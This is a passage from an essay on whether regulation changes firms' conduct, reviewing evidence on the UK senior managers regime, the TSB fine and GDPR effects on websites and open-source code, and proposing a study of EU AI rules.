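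The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) reports that 94 per cent of the senior managers and 96 per cent of the firms that responded to a survey said the regime had improved behaviour in the industry. The authority acknowledged that a regulator's survey of the firms it regulates needs cautious interpretation. In separate surveys by the Banking Standards Board, the proportion of bank employees who agreed that senior leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong, rose from 58 per cent in 2016 to 66 per cent in 2019. There was no comparison group, so the rise could have had other causes.

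Evidence from interviews is more mixed. Some of the industry insiders interviewed for *Accountability in UK Financial Services* (Hickman and Brener, 2024) described more conscientious decisions and clearer records of them. Others described managers who called in lawyers and avoided risk to protect themselves. Australia has a similar regime for banks. A study of it, also based on a survey and interviews, found that the regime made senior executives feel more accountable and encouraged more diligent behaviour (Sheedy and Canestrari‐Soh, 2023, *Does executive accountability enhance risk management and risk culture?*).

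There are far fewer records of what managers did. British firms must notify the regulator when they discipline someone for breaking the conduct rules. In about four and a half years, the Prudential Regulation Authority received 16 notifications about senior managers, or roughly one a year for every 2,200 senior posts. Managers may have behaved well, or firms may have been reluctant to punish and report them. Edmondson found a similar ambiguity in hospitals' error counts. Firms also reported cutting pay after nearly 400 risk events between 2014 and 2018, but the authority could not confirm that the regime had led to more or larger cuts.

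One enforcement case closely resembles the insurer's position. In April 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers' data to a new computer platform, which failed immediately and disrupted all TSB branches. Carlos Abarca, the chief information officer, was responsible for TSB's compliance with the rules on outsourcing. He had assured the board that the main supplier was ready, but had not made sure that the supplier had given TSB enough evidence of this. The Prudential Regulation Authority later fined him £81,620, and regulators fined the bank £48.65 million.

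The platform failed two years after the regime came into force, even though a named executive had a specific duty and a personal risk of punishment. The fine gives other executives a reason to demand test results before they vouch for a supplier. Whether those demands reach the engineers who run the tests depends on the levels of management in between.

The regime seems to have had less effect below senior management. For its *Senior Managers and Certification Regime Banking Stocktake Report*, the Financial Conduct Authority interviewed people at 15 banking firms about three years after the regime began. Senior managers could explain their own duties clearly, but many firms could not say what a breach of the conduct rules would look like in their business, and some had made less progress below the top level. The authority did find signs that firms had tightened their approval of new products,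 which is its closest finding to a changed release rule. It did not check the firms' documents.

The regime's certification rules, which cover staff below senior managers, may soon change. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, the government plans to remove them from legislation so that regulators can design a more flexible version. HFW's *Key update on SM&CR reforms* reports that the government and regulators want to halve the regime's overall burden while keeping individual accountability.

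### What data protection law changed on websites and in code

Researchers can measure the effects of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) more directly, because a visitor's browser reveals which outside companies a website works with. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular websites during 2018 through a connection that appeared to be in France. They recorded the suppliers each site used for services such as advertising and audience measurement.

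A week after enforcement of the GDPR began on 25 May 2018, the number of links between websites and suppliers had fallen by 15 per cent. Three-quarters of the fall had come within two days of that date. Somebody had to change the sites' code or settings to cut those links, so the law affected technical work.

The cuts partly fit the idea that firms respond to expected costs. Fines under the GDPR can reach 4 per cent of a firm's worldwide revenue, even if little of it comes from Europe. Sites with a small share of European users cut more suppliers than sites with a large share, possibly because they risked a fine based on all their revenue for the sake of a few visitors. Hundreds of other websites blocked European users altogether, much as polymer suppliers had refused to serve implant makers.

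Websites were more likely to keep their largest suppliers, and a measure of market concentration rose by 17 per cent. Google and Facebook gained the most relative to other suppliers. If integrators respond to AI rules in the same way, they may drop small tool builders and depend even more on a few large labs, whether or not those labs' products are safer.

By the end of 2018, websites' total use of suppliers had returned to its pre-GDPR level, although their use of advertising suppliers was still 6 per cent lower. Regulators issued few fines that year, and none in this industry until the end of 2020. Weak enforcement may have encouraged the rebound, but websites had already been adding suppliers for years before the GDPR, and Johnson and colleagues had no clean comparison group to separate the two causes.

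The GDPR also created work for programmers. *An Exploratory Mixed-Methods Study on General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) Compliance* (Franke, Brantly and colleagues, 2024) compared 15,731 proposed changes to open-source software that mentioned the GDPR with the same number of other changes to the same projects. The median GDPR change added 57 lines of code and affected four files, compared with 19 lines and two files for the others. GDPR changes also involved more discussion during review. All these differences were statistically significant, but the effect sizes were small.

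The comparison shows that a legal duty can reach people who have little liability themselves. Companies that use open-source software still have to comply with the GDPR, and may ask the software's developers for the features they need to do so. The comparison does not show that the GDPR increased programmers' total work, because it compares types of change, not projects before and after the law.

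Franke and colleagues also surveyed 56 open-source developers, mostly recruited through Twitter and Reddit. Forty-one said the GDPR had affected how they developed software. One team had added a review by GDPR consultants for features that handled users' data. Another developer, who had consulted lawyers, called it "mostly a box ticking exercise". Ten respondents complained that the requirements were unclear. One respondent said that data protection had previously been an afterthought, but companies now at least considered what they were doing wrong.

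### Whether AI law will do the same

These studies concern polymers, banks, websites and privacy code. They do not measure whether AI rules or lawsuits have changed release checks, documentation or the choice of suppliers. Much of the relevant law is too new to have had its full effect, and the EU's main duties for high-risk AI systems do not apply until December 2027. Some firms may prepare early, but the websites' last-minute cuts suggest that many will wait until the deadline is close.

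The GDPR also gave engineers some specific tasks, such as asking for consent or deleting a user's data on request. A duty to share whatever information is "necessary" with another firm is harder to turn into a task. The password experiments suggest that managers who want AI law to change engineers' work should turn it into specific instructions, such as rechecking the old claims after every model update.

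Researchers could use the 2027 deadline to test this. Software that screens job applicants will come under the high-risk rules, while an assistant that handles claims for damaged roofs probably will not. From early 2027, a study could record how often the makers of both kinds of product re-run their tests after a model update, and whether a failed test delays a release. If the makers of screening software started testing more after the deadline and the others did not, the law would be the most likely explanation. The researchers would need access to the firms' logs, because these tests, unlike a website's suppliers, can't be seen from outside.
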